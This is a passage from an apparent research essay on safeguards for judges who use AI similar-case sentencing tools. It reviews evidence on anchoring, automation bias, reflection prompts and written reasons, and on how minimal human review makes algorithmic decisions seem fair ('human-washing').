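There is only weak evidence that recording a first opinion before seeing the display improves judges' decisions. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, judging first made no significant difference to accuracy once people had seen wrong advice. Recording a first opinion is more useful for measuring how much weight judges give the advice. But a judge who expects superiors to read the recorded opinion might enter whatever figure the tool usually displays. The records would probably be more honest if only researchers could see them.

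The evidence for showing judges the spread of past sentences and contrary cases is indirect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises research in which people relied more on automated aids that recommended a specific action than on aids that only supported their analysis. People also relied more on aids that did not show a confidence level for each case. The paper cites a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down a healthy engine. It misled 75% of the pilots who used it, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. These findings favour showing judges cases over showing them an answer.

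However, the experiments with price ranges found no significant difference between the influence of a range and a single figure, so adding a spread may not weaken anchoring. Contrary cases could also make sentences vary more, as widely separated demands did in Mainz. A court that measures success by uniformity might then remove the contrary cases, even if they made judges think harder.

A judge can also consider the opposite by listing reasons why the displayed figure might be wrong before choosing a sentence. Teichman and Zamir, in a review of research on how courts decide, cite a 2000 paper by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer which concludes that considering the opposite counteracts selective accessibility, the process in which a high number brings incriminating facts to mind. The remedy may not help if numbers influence judges in some other way. When the display is right, the exercise may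 lead the judge to reject a good suggestion. Its effect on judges who use similar-case tools remains untested.

Requiring judges to give reasons for following a suggestion would address the imbalance that warnings create, but the evidence on writing reasons is mixed. Liu's earlier experiment with Chinese judges supports the requirement, but Teichman and Zamir also list a 2019 paper by Liu and Li about the legal techniques that judges use to rationalise biased decisions. Language models weaken this remedy further, because a judge who has not compared the cases could have one draft the reasons. The requirement would work better if judges had to state, in their own words, the most important difference between the pending case and the closest one on the list.

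Jovchevski and colleagues propose two design features that make users stop and think. Reflection machines prompt users to reconsider their decisions. In philosophy, defeaters are pieces of information that count against a belief or against trusting its source. In a similar-case tool, a reflection machine might prompt the judge to name the fact that would change the sentence, and a defeater might be a note that the program could not read part of the file. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for these features on philosophical grounds and do not test them.

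Their distinction between weak and strong automation bias helps predict where prompts would work. In the weak form, people follow the machine without looking at easily available contradictory evidence. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A prompt to open the judgments could help a judge who hasn't read them, but it would do little for one who has read them and still assumes that the program is more reliable. Prompts may not help even in the weak form, since displaying "Verify" on the screen had no significant effect in the flight simulator. Jovchevski and colleagues add that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias. If a judge has no time to read the cases, a prompt only adds another click, and the court has to reduce the workload.

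Explanations are another way to prompt reflection. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants made parole decisions without help, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by explanations of their fairness. According to its title, the explanations made decisions fairer. The sample was small and the participants were not judges, so the result justifies testing such explanations in court but not yet relying on them.

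### Public approval of minimal review

Courts can't judge these safeguards by whether the public finds them fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. People consider machine decisions less fair than a human judge's, but this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even if the human hardly examined it.

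NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of a seminar on the project, reports that the researchers varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief. The brief review was enough to close the gap. An earlier version of the study, which ACLE (2025) announced for a seminar in Amsterdam, compared the same three kinds of court using more than 4,800 observations.

In the published study, human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. According to NJB's summary, black participants also saw a smaller initial difference between human and machine courts. These are American social categories, so the results may not carry over to Chinese defendants.

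A smaller experiment by Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, supports the same conclusion. Its 264 participants rated legal decisions by a human and an AI together about as fair as those by a human alone, and rated decisions by an AI alone as less fair. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness, while the chance to contest a decision did. That study may not have concerned courts, which could explain the conflict. Still, it suggests that people care about being able to object, and to do that they need to know what the judge relied on.

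Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal human review can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Their experiments measured how fair a procedure seemed, not whether its decisions were right. A defendant who hears that a judge made the final decision may feel fairly treated even if the judge accepted a suggested sentence after a few seconds. The official rule that AI only assists Chinese judges could reassure people in the same way, regardless of how judges actually use the AI.

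Green (2021) reached a related conclusion by studying policies instead of public opinion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. It found that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harm from the algorithms. Green proposes requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. Under this proposal, before using a similar-case tool, a court would have to test whether judges notice when the display is wrong.
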